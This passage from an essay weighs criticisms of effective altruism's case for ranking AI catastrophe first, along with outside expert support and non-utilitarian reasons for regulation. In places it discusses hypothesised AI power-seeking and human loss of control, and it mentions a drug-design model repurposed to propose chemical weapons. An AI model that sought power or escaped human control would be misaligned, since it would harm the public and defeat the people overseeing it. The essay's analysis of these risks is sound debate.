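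| **Industry ties:** the movement depends on the companies it should restrain | Solvability, and trust in the messenger | The probability of catastrophe may be higher, and outside regulation matters more |
| **Distraction:** talk of catastrophe draws effort away from present harms | Choice of remedy, and the net good the work does | The danger is the same, and so is the case for research that takes little from other work |
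| **Partiality:** we owe more to our own family and country | Value of the outcome | A catastrophe would kill our own families and fellow citizens too |
| **Doubts about agency:** AI systems won't have dangerous goals of their own | Probability | People could still misuse AI or seize power with it |

No criticism in the table is mainly about neglectedness. Growth in AI safety spending has weakened that step of the argument more than any of the critics have.

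Only doubts about agency bear directly on the probability that people lose control. Thorstad notes that many arguments for power-seeking treat an AI system as having goals and trying to achieve them as fully as possible, which may not be an accurate description. If it is inaccurate enough, the first two of 80,000 Hours' claims are false and there is no takeover to fear. Other dangers would remain, because a person can use an AI system to cause harm even if the system has no goals of its own. Swoboda and colleagues, for example, describe a system for designing medicines that researchers repurposed in 2022 to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

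Some of the political criticisms affect the probability of catastrophe, though they often raise it, which critics might not expect. The clearest example is the criticism of industry ties. If AI companies put profit before safety and the people who should restrain them have become too lenient, the careless deployment that 80,000 Hours predicts in its fourth claim becomes more likely. Carlsmith originally estimated a 40% chance that the problem would grow until humanity as a whole lost power. Someone who believes that companies will hide their failures and resist regulation might raise that to 60%, which would increase the total from about 5% to nearly 8%.

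A critic who believes the AI industry is reckless should also be less hopeful about the safety research that effective altruists fund. Suppose companies ignore half of what safety researchers find, so that an extra researcher removes half as large a share of the risk. If the risk is also one and a half times as high, the researcher does about three-quarters as much good as before. The critic therefore has a reason to worry more about AI and to campaign for laws instead of funding research, and it would be odd for her to conclude that the danger is a fantasy.

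Loyalty to one's country can also raise the risk if it shapes policy. A government that thinks only about staying ahead of China will be reluctant to slow its own AI companies down, and a race leaves them less time to test their systems.

Concentrated funding affects the argument less directly. If a few donors have backed the wrong research, the field may have missed a danger or wasted years on a remedy that doesn't work. This possibility makes every estimate less certain, but the true figure could be either higher or lower.

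### How much support comes from outside the movement

If the main reason for distrust is that one community selects for one belief, the views of people outside that community are valuable evidence. Defenders usually begin with a one-sentence statement from May 2023, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists some of the signatories, including the chief executives Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, writers of standard AI textbooks, AI professors from Chinese universities, and scholars who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, but Meta's leaders did not sign.

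Open Philanthropy, an EA funder, gave the organisation behind the statement $5.16 million six months before the statement, according to *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*, and another $1.87 million that October, according to *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*. But paying an organisation's running costs doesn't buy the opinion of a famous scientist who signs its statement, and many of the signatories had made their careers elsewhere.

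The greater weakness is that a list of signatures includes only people who agree, so it can't show what share of experts would have refused to sign. One stated aim of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was to make it widely known that a growing number of experts take extreme risks seriously. The statement achieved that, but it gave no probability for those risks.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is better evidence. The series originated with the governments that met at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel. Over 100 experts contributed, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to remain a tool under human control. The British government commissioned the report and the UK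 AI Security Institute hosts its secretariat, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

Governments could have ignored the subject if only effective altruists cared about it, and a group that includes prominent sceptics is a much better check than a list of people who agree. The separation isn't complete, though, because Carina Prunkl, one of the report's first-named authors, also wrote the paper with Swoboda and the Future of Life Institute's Risto Uuk that defends talk of existential risk against the charge that it is a distraction. People also sometimes cite the report for more than it supports. It recommends combining several kinds of safeguard, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour and reporting incidents, but it endorses no particular policy and does not rank AI against malaria or nuclear war.

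Other official work has followed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a preliminary report by a United Nations scientific panel, dated 1 July, and a framework for managing frontier AI risks that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published later that month. These documents show that concern about advanced AI extends beyond Oxford and San Francisco.

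Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio are probably the best-known individual witnesses. Both won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and their work on neural networks led to today's AI systems. Their warnings about those systems cast doubt on the value of their own life's work, which we would not expect from people who believe whatever suits them. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Bengio signed the extinction statement that year and has since led the international report.

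LawZero, the non-profit Bengio launched in 2025 to develop safer AI, took early money from two EA donors, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. He was already issuing warnings by then, so the money can't explain why he began. As with Morganroth, funders chose someone who already held the view. It is still reasonable to think he is sincere, but he owes some of his prominence since then to donors who agree with him.

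People who don't depend on the movement for money can still get their ideas from it. If Hinton and Bengio had reached their conclusions by reading Bostrom, their agreement would be weaker evidence than if each had reached them independently. There is some evidence that concern doesn't depend on the movement's literature. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of 111 AI experts, 78% of whom agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the central idea in the argument about power-seeking, so more than half must have agreed without knowing the term.

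That result is encouraging for people who worry about AI, but "catastrophic risks" could mean many things besides a takeover. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like instrumental convergence. Learning about the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may seek them out.

The outside support is good evidence that AI could do enormous harm and that governments should prepare for it, but weak evidence for any particular probability of extinction. It is barely relevant to whether one more graduate should work on AI or malaria.

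### Reasons that do not depend on effective altruism

Effective altruists usually argue from how much good an extra person or dollar could do. Someone who rejects this reasoning may still have strong reasons to act on AI risk.

One reason concerns consent. A man who stores explosives in his cellar wrongs the family next door even if nothing explodes, and even if he expects to make a fortune and give most of it away. If AI companies are putting everyone's lives at risk, they are doing something similar to billions of people, few of whom have agreed to the risk and none of whom can avoid it by moving.

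One objection to requiring people's consent before putting them at risk is that the rule would ban cars, since every driver might kill a pedestrian. Driving differs from AI development because drivers mostly accept the same risk from others, obey rules that voters can change, and carry insurance for the people they injure. An AI company that caused human extinction would leave nobody to compensate. A reasonable version of the consent principle would allow risky projects if the danger is tiny or if the public has approved them through a fair process. The size of the risk therefore still matters, but the argument doesn't have to count future generations.

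This reason also puts the duty on different people. Companies would have to stop or seek permission, and regulators would have to make them do so, but a nurse would not have to retrain as an AI researcher. The same reason may even forbid helping to build dangerous systems in order to make them a little safer, which many effective altruists recommend. Chappell thinks the movement can accept such limits, since its core ideas don't require people to do harm whenever the total benefit is greater.

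Governments have a further reason, which is their duty to protect their citizens. Even people who want a very small state usually think it should stop one group of citizens from killing the rest. Governments inspect nuclear reactors for this reason, without first having to prove that a meltdown is the world's most pressing problem. They can justify testing AI models for dangerous abilities in the same way.

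Ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports the same conclusion, at least if safety measures work. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. Suppose a programme removed one hundredth of the superforecasters' 0.38% risk. On average it would save about 13,000 of the 340 million people in the United States. That is worth about $130 billion, roughly 70 times what the main AI safety funders expect to give this year. If the programme removed only one ten-thousandth of the risk, it would be worth about $1.3 billion, which is less than they are already giving. Economists would lower both figures somewhat, because the forecast runs to 2100 and they discount later benefits. The calculation leaves out foreigners and people not yet born, but like the movement's own calculations, it depends heavily on how much the work achieves.

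### Serious action and first place

The claim that AI risk deserves serious action is different from the claim that it deserves priority over everything else, though people on both sides often argue for one as if it were the other. Serious action requires only that the danger is more than negligible, that some available measure would reduce it, and that the measure's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Similarly, a city can require sprinklers in tall buildings without showing that fire is worse than cancer.

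To put AI first, one has to accept several further claims:

- We can compare very different problems, such as extinction, poverty and injustice, well enough to rank them.
- Strangers matter enough that we should work on whichever problem is worst, even if another is closer to home.
- An extra person or dollar achieves more on AI than anywhere else.
- Either future generations count for a great deal, or the risk and the chance of reducing it are both high enough for AI to win on the lives of people now alive.

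Most of the moral criticism applies only to these further claims. If Crary is right that there is no common scale for wellbeing and justice, that seriously undermines 80,000 Hours' ranking, but a government can still require tests of dangerous models.

Neglectedness also matters far more to the claim that AI should come first than to the claim that it is dangerous. If AI safety keeps attracting money and people, AI might stop being the best use of an extra career even if the danger stays the same or grows. 80,000 Hours would then have to change its advice, but governments would have no reason to relax their rules.

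Defenders of the ranking sometimes appeal to the scientists who signed the 2023 statement. Those scientists called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, while 80,000 Hours ranks AI above both. The scientists could agree on the statement without deciding how much future people count or where the next donation would do the most good.
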